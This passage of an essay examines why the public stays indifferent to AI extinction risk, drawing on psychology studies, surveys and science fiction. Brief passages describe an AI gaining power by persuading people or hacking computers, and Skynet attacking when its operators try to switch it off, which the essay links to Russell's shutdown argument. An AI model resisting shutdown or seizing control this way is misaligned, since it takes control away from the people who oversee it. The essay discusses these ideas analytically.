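Listing the causes made the infection seem more likely, but putting a small number beside each one more than cancelled the effect. In another of their experiments, some people read that a medicine gave 70 per cent of patients a headache by acting on one protein. Others read that it did so in 70.001 per cent, because a second protein accounted for the extra 0.001. The second group judged a headache less likely, rating it 6.9 out of 10, compared with 7.5 in the first group. Karmarkar and Kupor think people come closer to averaging the probabilities of the causes than adding them up.

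These were medical risks with a stated total, whereas nobody can state the total risk of an AI catastrophe. Still, the results suggest that people will find a frightening list of ways it could happen, given without numbers, more convincing than an honest list that includes them.

The evidence for the other half of the campaigner's dilemma, that people don't believe vague warnings, is weaker than campaigners tend to assume. The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI is very vague, yet most Americans agreed with it, though they didn't make AI a priority. If a detailed story helps, it may be because it gives people something to keep in mind after they have agreed with the warning.

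### Losing to a stronger player

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares offer a way out of the dilemma in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Someone playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can be confident of losing without being able to predict its moves. Anyone who could always predict them could play as well as Stockfish. In the same way, they argue, people can predict that they would lose to a superhuman AI without knowing how. The book also tells a story about an AI called Sable, but they present it as one illustration and don't claim to know the details.

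The argument is right that being unable to tell a sceptic exactly how an AI would kill us is a poor reason to doubt the outcome when there is other evidence for it. A beginner about to lose to Stockfish couldn't say exactly how they would lose either.

Chess ratings summarise the results of millions of games. By the standard formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent of the available points. Nobody has a comparable record of contests between humanity and a superhuman AI.

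The rules of chess also settle matters that are in dispute with AI. The two players want opposite things and start with equal forces, and neither can add pieces or switch the other off. The starting position matters a lot, since a strong amateur can beat Stockfish if the engine plays without its queen. In the real world, people start with nearly all the pieces, including the power stations, the data centres and the armies. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI could gain pieces by persuading people or breaking into computers, and that companies are already handing some over. They may be right, but that claim needs evidence from outside chess.

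Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI becomes far more capable than people in the ways that matter and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that its aims are opposed to ours. Suppose also that such a system would have a 95 per cent chance of winning, which concedes almost everything to the chess argument. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95, or about 24 per cent. That would be a terrible risk, but it is far below the certainty in the book's title, and nearly all of the doubt comes from the first two conditions, which the chess comparison takes for granted.

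The argument gives people a good reason to stop trying to picture an AI catastrophe, but it does little to help them imagine one. If fear depends on being able to picture a threat, someone could accept every step of the argument without feeling afraid.

### Underestimating growth

Some people find *AI 2027* hard to believe because the events in it happen so fast. People tend to underestimate how fast something grows when it multiplies by a constant factor in each period, and imagine growth closer to a straight line. This tendency is called exponential growth bias.

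In the classic experiments, reported in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55, 148) and asked for its value five years later. Each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. In experiments of this kind, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the people to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help, and neither did everyday experience with things that grow.

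AI provides a recent example. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which an AI system fails half the time. By its estimates, GPT-4, released in March 2023, could manage tasks of about three and a half minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, tasks of about an hour. Someone who extended a straight line through those two points, adding about two and a half minutes a month, would have expected an hour and a half by March 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated that month, managed at least 16 hours. The straight-line forecast was too low by a factor of ten or more, though the exact error is unknown because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

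Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this bias weakens *AI 2027* in particular, because readers lack an intuition for the growth it describes and so dismiss it as unrealistic. This is a reasonable inference from research on how people judge growth in general. A direct test would measure how much each reader underestimates the growth of a series like the pollution index, then check whether the readers who underestimate it most are also the ones who find *AI 2027* far-fetched.

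Even if people do underestimate exponential growth in AI, that bias can't explain much indifference by itself. Someone who underestimates growth will expect powerful AI later than it arrives, but will still expect it. People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that exponential growth will continue indefinitely. An epidemic grows exponentially only until it starts to run out of people to infect, and AI progress could run short of money, chips or electricity. Someone who doubts that a trend will continue for another five years may therefore understand exponential growth well.

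### Anders and Dupuy

The German philosopher Günther Anders, who spent much of his life writing about the atomic bomb, argued that the problem goes deeper than these biases. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956), he claimed that people can make far more than they can imagine. With enough technology, a crew can kill a hundred thousand people in a morning, but no one in the crew can picture that many deaths, let alone mourn them. Anders called this difference between making and imagining the Promethean gap, after the Titan who gave fire to humans. He concluded that people have a duty to stretch their imagination until it matches what they make. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton later described a related numbing among people who live with nuclear weapons.

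The idea seems to fit AI in one respect, since developers say openly that they can't foresee everything their systems will do. But Anders was complaining that people could not take in a known fact, because by 1956 everyone knew what an atomic bomb does to a city. With AI, nobody knows which catastrophe to imagine, or whether there will be one. Stretching the imagination is good advice for people who already have the right picture, but it makes a wrong picture more vivid and, the flood experiment suggests, more believable.

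In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an Enlightened Catastrophism", 2002), Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher influenced by Anders, claims instead that we do not believe what we know. People can correctly repeat what they have learned about a coming disaster, but they don't plan as if it were true. Dupuy draws on the philosopher Henri Bergson's memory of August 1914. Until war was declared, Bergson had thought it both probable and impossible. Once it had begun, it seemed almost ordinary. Dupuy thinks that catastrophes are generally like this, and that people accept them as possible only after they have happened.

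His remedy is to treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, so that people believe in it enough to prevent it. He illustrates this with a parable by Anders, in which Noah grows tired of warning people about the flood and dresses in mourning for those it will kill. When people ask who has died, he tells them that they have. That evening a carpenter comes to help build the ark, so that the mourning may turn out to be false. The obvious drawback is that a person who treats an uncertain disaster as certain stops asking how likely it is, and would treat a disaster that was never going to happen the same way.

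Anders and Dupuy argued from history and reflection and ran no experiments, but experiments could still provide evidence about their claims. If Anders is right that a failure of imagination keeps people from acting, helping them imagine a catastrophe should make them more likely to act. Researchers could randomly assign people to spend ten minutes on a detailed AI scenario, on the bare statement that AI might kill everyone, or on something unrelated, then count how many in each group wrote to a politician in the following month. If the first group felt more fear but was no more likely to write than the others, the obstacle would have to be something else.

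Dupuy's claim is harder to test, because behaviour that looks like disbelief may have a better explanation. The voters who expected extinction but left AI out of their top two issues may not believe what they know, or they may hardly have held the belief in the first place. Saving for a pension isn't clear evidence of disbelief either, since Denise, with her estimate of one in ten, should keep saving for the other 90 per cent.

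A better test would be to ask people who give very high odds to do something that makes sense only if they mean it. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky 100 dollars, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back 200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not wiped out humanity by 2030. Researchers could offer strangers similar terms over 20 years. Someone who sincerely put the chance of extinction in that time at 90 per cent would expect to repay only 20 dollars on average, and should be glad to take the money. Someone who named that figure but refused the offer would look a lot like the person Dupuy describes. People short of cash might accept whatever they believed, so researchers would have to compare people who needed the 100 dollars equally badly.

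## Why do vast stakes and distant dangers stir so little feeling?

People's feelings about a danger grow much more slowly than the number of lives it threatens, and sometimes don't grow at all. Dangers that seem far off also tend to feel abstract. Either pattern could explain why someone accepts that AI might kill everyone and still feels calm. But some of the best-known evidence for these patterns is weaker than it looks, and research on dread predicts that the public should fear AI more than experts do.

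### Birds in oil ponds

Scope insensitivity is the failure of concern to grow in proportion to the number of lives or goods at stake. The standard example is known as the seabird study, although it concerned migratory waterfowl. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reports a survey of 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia. The survey described waterfowl that die after landing on ponds of waste oil, and a regulation that would require owners to cover the ponds with wire netting, which everyone would pay for through higher prices. One group read that the netting would save about 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Each shopper then gave the most their household would agree to pay each year.

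The average offers were 80, 78 and 88 dollars, and the median was 25 dollars in all three groups. People offered on average only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds, and even that difference could easily be due to chance. The average offer per bird fell from 4 cents to less than 0.05 cents.

Even if each extra bird matters a little less than the one before, that alone can't explain why the offers were so flat. If payments had grown only with the square root of the number of birds, the third group would still have offered ten times as much as the first. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues later suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and pay according to how the picture makes them feel, with little regard for the number of birds.

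The study has weaknesses, though. The researchers also told people what share of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl was dying: "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent". Anyone who went by the percentages would have thought that hardly any birds were dying, whichever version they saw. Each person also saw only one of the three numbers. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, points out in the foreword to the second edition that shoppers in a real market can compare products, and that people respond more to scale when a survey lets them compare too. The economist Richard Carson reviewed surveys of this kind in 1997 and found some response to scale in most of them.

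Exxon paid for the study after the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. The company expected a damages claim based on similar surveys, so it stood to gain if the study discredited them. According to Boyle, Exxon put no pressure on the team.

Warnings about AI resemble the version of the study in which people see only one number. Someone who hears that AI could kill all 8 billion people rarely hears at the same time about a danger that could kill 8 million. If Desvousges and colleagues are right about how people respond to a single number, the two warnings would worry people about equally.

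### Statistics and single victims

Most people will go to great lengths to help one person in trouble, but the psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007) that they often become numb when that person is one of many. He calls this psychic numbing, a term he took from Lifton. In his view, death tolls are dry statistics that don't produce feeling and so don't move people to act. He was writing about genocide, and he concluded that people can't rely on their moral feelings to stop one and need laws and institutions that don't depend on those feelings.

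Slovic's argument doesn't fully apply to extinction, because people care about the proportion of a group they can save as well as the number. The Australian Psychological Society describes a 1997 study in which people were more willing to send aid to a refugee camp of 11,000 than to one of 250,000, although the aid would save the same number of lives in each. By that logic, extinction should move people a great deal, because the whole group is at risk.

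The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to help one named person than to help people described by statistics. In the best-known experiment, published by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic in 2007, people who were paid to take a survey could donate some of the money. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. An AI catastrophe that hasn't happened has no identifiable victims, so the effect seems to offer a simple explanation for public indifference.

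But the effect may be close to zero. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the work with about 1,000 people in 2023 and found no sign of it. A 2016 meta-analysis had already found an average correlation of just 0.05. Campaigners shouldn't expect the right human face to do much to make people care about AI.

This failure is little evidence for or against scope insensitivity, which is a different claim. A person could give the same amount whether shown Rokia or a statistic, and still give no more to help a million children than to help a thousand.

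### Is losing everyone much worse than losing most people?

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a question to find out what people think is bad about extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of it to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at Oxford. It describes three outcomes:

- A: there is no catastrophe;
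- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population;
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills 100 per cent.

Most people ranked A best and C worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between A and B or between B and C.

With 8 billion people alive, B kills 6.4 billion more people than A, and C kills another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only those deaths should therefore say that the difference between A and B is greater. But after B, the survivors can rebuild, and humanity might last for millions of years, while after C it has no future. Parfit thought that this made the difference between B and C greater, and Schubert and his colleagues say that people who share that judgment find extinction "uniquely bad".

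Only 23 per cent of the British group found extinction uniquely bad. To see why, the researchers gave other people different versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, any surviving humans would eventually have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

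| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked A best and C worst.*

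Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims' suffering and neglect the long run. The zebra and sterility versions weaken the feeling for victims, and in both countries more people then found extinction uniquely bad, although the American increase for sterility was too small to rule out chance. People given the reminder were told that humanity could recover from B and would have no future after C. That is most of Parfit's argument, so some of them may just have given the answer it suggested. Even so, half of the British group and three-fifths of the American group didn't change their answer.

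The researchers also asked people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected and then answered the plain question, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. The group is small, and its members may have learned this view from the movement they joined. Still, the result suggests that some people who complain about public indifference start from a moral judgement most of the public doesn't share.

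This disagreement can't explain indifference to AI, though. People who pick the first difference are responding to the number of deaths, and they still think that losing 6.4 billion people would be terrible. Their answer explains why they might rank extinction only a little above a catastrophe that kills most of humanity, but not why they would rank both below the cost of living.

### Understanding the stakes without changing priorities

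*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 63 per cent of 185 Americans, asked about extinction by itself, agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another 251 ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

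Americans in these surveys gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of human extinction this century from any cause. Their median answer for how high that chance would have to be before preventing extinction should be the top priority was 30 per cent. In China the medians were 15 and 40 per cent. Most people seem to agree that extinction would be a disaster but think it is too unlikely to be the top priority.

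In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, researchers tried to make the scale of extinction easier to grasp. They asked half of the group how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, and then asked the same question about all of humanity. Starting with the city lowered the median answer for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent. Even that is very high for someone who sets priorities by the number of lives at stake. The world has 8,000 times as many people as the city, so if they would make a 10 per cent risk to the city the top priority, they should do the same for a risk to humanity of about one in 80,000.

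When these people then weighed extinction against healthcare, education and other issues, their priorities were no different from those of people who hadn't considered the city. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the other issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), they averaged 0.64 and the others 0.54.

A second experiment, with 568 Americans, tested whether learning to combine a probability with a number of deaths would change people's priorities. Some participants had 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the two. Most of them learned the method, but their priorities were almost the same as those of the untrained participants (−0.69 compared with −0.68). The training even lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction, from 12 to 5 per cent.

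These results count against the idea that people would put extinction first if they grasped its scale. Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be fairly fixed, but acknowledge that they didn't properly test whether people simply care more about those who are suffering now. Both groups in the first experiment leaned slightly towards preventing extinction, while both groups in the second leaned away from it. The two experiments asked their questions differently, which may have affected the answers more than either lesson did.

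### Dangers that feel far away

Psychological distance is the sense that something is far off in time, place, social relation or likelihood. According to construal-level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think more abstractly about events that seem further away. For example, someone moving house in a year thinks of the move as a fresh start, but thinks about boxes and a van when it is a week away.

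The theory seems to fit AI well. "Loss of control" is about as abstract as "a fresh start", which makes it hard to fear. In the April 2023 survey, more than half of the Americans who thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years seem to have expected it to take over a decade. The technology is close by, and Denise, the school-bus dispatcher, has a chatbot open on her desk. But the catastrophe has no date or place and may never happen.

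Psychologists have become less confident in the theory, however. A 2015 meta-analysis found that distance had a medium-sized average effect on abstract thinking. In 2022 Maier and another group of colleagues reanalysed this kind of evidence, correcting for journals' preference for positive results. They concluded that the literature had substantially overestimated both the size of the effects and the evidence for them. Remote events may still feel abstract, but the theory is not a settled account of why people ignore them. Indifference could also come first, leading people to describe a danger as far away.

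### Writing oneself into a disaster

If distance is part of the problem, bringing a danger closer should help. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and methods published in advance. The first, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and the second, with 894, was about attacks on satellites.

People first described their circumstances to an AI system, which wrote the opening of a story about their life. In the science story, for example, they had to wait 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut the grants that train specialists. They then continued the story for six or seven minutes, with short suggestions from the system. For comparison, some people read an expert-written story about the same issue, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting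 a celebrity.

Writing a story about themselves made people feel closer to both risks. Compared with reading the expert-written story, it raised closeness by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites, so the average writer would feel closer to the risk than about 64 per cent of readers. Compared with writing about something unrelated, the increases were 0.80 and 0.90.

Views about policy changed less reliably. Compared with the expert-written story, support for satellite security rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16. Compared with unrelated writing, support for science funding rose by 0.10, which could be due to chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security. In line with this, the change in support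 for science funding came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject.

The closeness results are less surprising than they look, because one of the two science questions asked whether people could clearly imagine how funding cuts would affect them personally, and they had just spent six minutes imagining this. The researchers also asked all their questions right after the task, so the feeling may have faded within days.

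Neither risk concerned AI, but a personal story would probably make an AI catastrophe feel closer too, at least for an hour. Whether it would change people's views is harder to predict. By autumn 2026, AI was constantly in the news and had begun to divide the parties, which makes it more like science funding than satellite security. But many people may never have thought about extinction from AI in any detail, and they could respond like the people who knew little about science funding.

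The satellite story worked partly by showing people that things they use every day, such as card payments, depend on satellites. A similar story might work for a gradual loss of human control, which would show up in jobs, banks and government offices. Extinction is harder to write about this way because the narrator would die, and it would also be harder to believe. The most common complaint about the satellite exercise was already that it was implausible, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

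### Why people should dread AI

Slovic's earlier work leads to the opposite prediction from psychic numbing. *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarised studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities, and two dimensions explained most of the variation. Hazards score high on the first, dread, when they seem uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic, and when the people who bear the risk aren't the ones who benefit. They score high on the second, the unknown, when they are new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Dread mattered more than the unknown. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more they wanted governments to regulate it.

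Nuclear power scored high on both. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts put it 20th. Experts' rankings followed yearly deaths. Ordinary people also considered things that a yearly death toll leaves out, such as the chance of a single enormous disaster, so Slovic didn't conclude that they were simply wrong.

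An AI catastrophe fits the description of a dreaded, unknown hazard almost perfectly, because it would be new, uncontrollable and fatal to people who never agreed to the risk. We would therefore expect the public to fear it more than experts do. The odds each group gave in 2023 fit that expectation, though stated odds may not reflect how much fear people feel. The comparison between the public and experts is also less reliable for AI than for nuclear power, because AI experts have no long record of yearly deaths to consult and disagree widely among themselves.

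Dread and numbing are compatible, because a hazard can frighten people badly and still frighten them no more when it threatens 8 billion people than when it threatens 8 million. Slovic's ratings also show how people judge a hazard once a researcher has named it, but they are weak evidence of how often people think about it in daily life. That fits the 2026 polls, in which people were concerned about AI but ranked it low among their priorities as voters.

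People's experience of ordinary AI may also weaken the dread. Denise's chatbot is familiar, she can close it, and it saves her time. In a study published in 2000, Slovic and his colleagues found that people who read about the benefits of a technology then judged its risks as lower, even though they had learned nothing new about the risks. If the same thing happens with AI, each time the chatbot helps Denise calm an angry parent, a catastrophe will seem a little less likely to her, whatever the real odds are.

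## Does science fiction make the danger easier or harder to believe?

Science fiction makes an AI catastrophe easier to picture, and studies of disaster films suggest that a vivid story can make people more worried, at least for a few weeks. Weaker evidence suggests that it gives people the wrong idea of what the danger would look like. Many people who warn about AI think films have discredited the subject by making serious warnings sound like film plots, but they mostly assert this without evidence.

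One person could experience all three effects. Denise, the school-bus dispatcher, could leave the cinema more afraid of AI, mistaken about how it might kill her, and less willing to mention the fear at work in case her colleagues laughed.

### The usual plots

Stories about deadly machines are much older than computers. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) describes Talos, a bronze giant in a Greek epic of the third century BC who patrols the shores of Crete and throws boulders at invaders.

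Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, does the job he was made to do. The story of machines that rebel took its modern form in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers out of something like living flesh. They come to resent their masters and kill every human except one, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

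Later films added other plots. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer called Skynet has started a nuclear war and sends a killer that looks like a man back in time. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in pods and use their body heat for power. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), an AI called the Entity takes over one nuclear arsenal after another until Tom Cruise's team traps it in a storage drive at the last moment.

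These stories differ from what researchers warn of in several ways. A dangerous AI system could act without a body, through the internet or through people it persuaded or paid. It would not need to be conscious or hate anyone. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example, a machine turns the whole planet into paperclips and destroys humanity "almost as an afterthought", as an essay from IEET, a technology think tank, describes it. There might also be no battle to win or villain to defeat if people gradually lost their influence over the economy.

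Science fiction is closer to researchers' warnings than critics of these films tend to suggest. In the 1991 sequel to *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks after its operators try to turn it off, which resembles Stuart Russell's argument that a machine pursuing a goal has a reason to stop people switching it off. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) is about a defence computer that has no robot body and never loses. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", robots ordered to protect people from harm do it so thoroughly that they no longer let people do anything for themselves. Writers have been telling such stories for decades, but most people remember other ones.

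### What the British public had heard

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal reviewed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and grouped the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. For example, people hope AI will free them from work and fear it will make them redundant.

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), then put the eight ideas to a representative sample of the British public. Of 1,078 people, 85 per cent had heard of AI and went on to answer questions about it:

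| What AI might do | Had heard this | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Make people over-reliant and replace them | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Make computers more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
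| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Cave and colleagues call the fourth idea "uprising". It was one of the best known, and 30 per cent of people thought it likely, while 16 per cent thought it unlikely. So people who knew the idea had not generally dismissed it as a film plot.

The label is misleading, though, because respondents read only that "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", with no mention of a revolt or deaths. Someone could agree because a computer had beaten them at chess. The 44 per cent who had heard the idea may have got it from a newspaper or a friend, so the survey can't show how many got it from fiction.

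Cave and colleagues asked 622 people to describe AI in their own words before showing them any other material about it. About 25 per cent mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction, and just two of those named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues suspect that people confuse AI with robots partly because films so often give AI a body. They also point out that the two fields overlap. The survey shows that many people confused AI with robots, but it doesn't show where the confusion came from.

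### Films as a source of images

A Hungarian study gives stronger evidence that people's images of AI come from films. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021 and 2022 and half in 2024 and 2025. None was studying science or engineering, and 45 did not like science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

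Fifty of the 60 students interviewed brought up science fiction without prompting. One answered the question about a bad future with "Like the Matrix!" and expected the interviewer to understand. Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven had referred to it. Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." More than half of the students found the bad future easier to imagine than the good one, which they tended to describe as something like a better robot vacuum cleaner.

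Fiction probably came up so often in Budapest and so rarely in Britain because participants were given different tasks. The British survey asked people to describe AI to a friend, which they could do without a story. The Hungarian students had to describe a disaster that had never happened, and films were the nearest thing to an example. People probably think of *The Terminator* when they need to picture a catastrophe, rather than every time they use a chatbot.

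Politicians and officials use the same images. In an article on science fiction and military AI, Reynolds (2023) quotes Robert Work, a former American deputy secretary of defence, wondering how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators". After President Biden watched an earlier *Mission: Impossible* film about the Entity in 2023, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had seen plenty more to worry about.

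Being able to picture the disaster did not make the students expect it. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and only six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most of the others thought the stories exaggerated something true. They typically put the worst futures 100 to 200 years away. People who expect a disaster in 2150 have little reason to write to a politician about it now, even if they can describe it in detail.

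The students interviewed after the release of ChatGPT relied less on films. Many had used AI themselves, and they talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. Some thought the new systems made the films look more realistic, while others thought using AI had shown how exaggerated the films were. These were a few dozen students in one city, so their answers are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

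### Reasoning from stories

Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained since 2007 that people reason from films as if they were evidence, a habit he calls generalising from fictional evidence. When he brought up advanced AI, people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. People who do this know the film is fiction, but they treat it like an episode from history and ask whether it will happen again.

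Yudkowsky objects that a story has to commit to one version of events, whereas a forecaster can give a 30 per cent chance to one outcome and 20 per cent to another. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put people in pods has therefore picked one detailed possibility from an enormous number, with no evidence for choosing it. The film also leads people to discuss who would win a war between humans and machines, instead of asking what aims a system might have or how its developers could check.

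This is a good argument against using films to predict anything, but it applies equally to using them to dismiss a prediction. City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?*, a newspaper column, calls Bostrom's paperclip scenario "very early science fiction" and compares it with "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a poem of 1797. In Goethe's poem, an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop, so the house floods. The broom has no malice and is doing what he told it to do. The comparison is apt, but the scenario isn't less likely because a poem contains a similar one. The columnist's claim that AI shows no sign of the general intelligence people have is a better argument, because evidence about AI could settle it.

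Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), suggests that fiction distorts people's sense of which disasters are realistic. Film-makers choose futures that make a good story. If a future seems plausible partly because it is familiar from films, people will overestimate the chance of heroes fighting off robot soldiers and underestimate disasters that would be dull to watch. Bostrom asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity dies out without warning and nothing replaces it. He calls this distortion good-story bias, and thinks that correcting for it might raise a person's estimate of the total risk as well as change which disasters they fear.

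Bostrom offers this as a supposition, and it fits what psychologists have found about how imagining an event affects how likely it seems. But recent polls don't obviously support it. If films had taught people to fear robot revolts above all, most Americans should worry more about AI acting by itself than about people misusing it. The Quinnipiac poll found the opposite. Films are also full of human villains with terrible weapons, so the poll doesn't refute Bostrom, but it does suggest that fear of rebellious machines hasn't crowded out other fears.

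### Does the resemblance make people laugh?

Sam Harris told his TED audience in 2016 that death by science fiction is fun to think about, unlike death by famine. He worried that people who ought to be frightened would find the subject cool. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the anthropologist Beth Singler also says that "dystopia can be fun".

Harris is surely right that people enjoy these stories, because they pay to see them, but that doesn't show that enjoyment makes them less likely to believe in the danger. In Szpunar and Schacter's experiment, repeatedly imagining an encounter made it seem more plausible, whether it was pleasant or unpleasant. People can also enjoy films about murder without doubting that murders happen. Harris's claim would need evidence that people who find AI disasters entertaining worry less about them than similar people who don't find them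 entertaining.

Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble films. They found a few students who had reacted against the gloom of the films and become more positive about AI, which they call a boomerang effect. These cases show that the effect can happen, but they are weak evidence that it explains public indifference in general, especially since most of the other students thought the films contained some truth.

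Another way to discredit the fear is to explain where it came from. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the idea that AI threatens human existence nonsense and asks why people believe it. His main answer is nuclear weapons, the only technology he thinks has ever posed such a threat. After 1945, films such as *On the Beach*, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Godzilla* portrayed uncontrolled science as a danger to humanity, and Lewis thinks people now apply the same story to AI. He also blames a loss of faith in government and the rewards for telling scary stories online.

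People connected computers with the atom bomb early on. When a pilot model of Alan Turing's ACE computer went on display, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb" (Oxford University Press, 2018). Newspapers at the time also speculated that machines might drive their human inventors extinct. But that idea can't have started with the bomb, because Čapek's robots had exterminated humanity on stage 24 years before Hiroshima.

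Even if Lewis had every detail right, his history would not show that the fear was mistaken. By his own account, the Cold War films were about a real danger. A person could get the idea of technological extinction from *Dr. Strangelove* and then find good or bad reasons for applying it to AI.

### Too much worry about Skynet

In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (2025), Agar and Vilaça argue that fiction makes people worry about AI too much. They borrow the idea of charisma from the sociologist Max Weber, who applied it to leaders whose followers credit them with exceptional powers. A version of it also appears in conservation, where the public cares about the Siberian tiger and ignores the sandy blind mole-rat. Agar and Vilaça think people likewise pay attention to Skynet and neglect climate change.

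Their argument has three steps:

1. People worry more about a danger if someone has told a gripping story about it, even if the story contains no new evidence.
2. People have a finite pool of worry, an idea from the psychologist Elke Weber, so more worry about one danger leaves less for the others.
3. Skynet is the most gripping extinction story around, so it takes worry away from climate change, pandemics and lost jobs.

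The first step is plausible, and disaster films provide some evidence for it. The other two are less convincing. If worry about one thing drove out worry about another, the COVID-19 pandemic should have made people less concerned about the climate. The social scientist Darrick Evensen and his colleagues compared British opinion in 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that it had.

The claim that fear of Skynet has crowded out concern about climate change also fits badly with people's unprompted answers, at least in Britain. In Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey of British adults, far more people wrote down climate change than AI as a likely cause of extinction. The gap may have narrowed, since AI has been in the news far more since then. But news about real systems would be what Agar and Vilaça call an intrinsic cause of worry, meaning that people are responding to new evidence.

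Agar and Vilaça say they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Without an estimate, they can show that films are a bad reason to worry, but not that people worry too much. If the risk is high, a film could frighten people into roughly the right amount of concern by accident. Agar and Vilaça accept this reasoning for climate change, where they welcome the boost that *The Day After Tomorrow* gave to public concern.

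### Killer robots in a survey

Few people have tested any of this. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter did so for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, and summarised the results in Good Authority. Campaigners who want a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using films to scare the public.

Young and Carpenter gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular science fiction films and series and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that films would be on their minds, and half answered afterwards. Young and Carpenter also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

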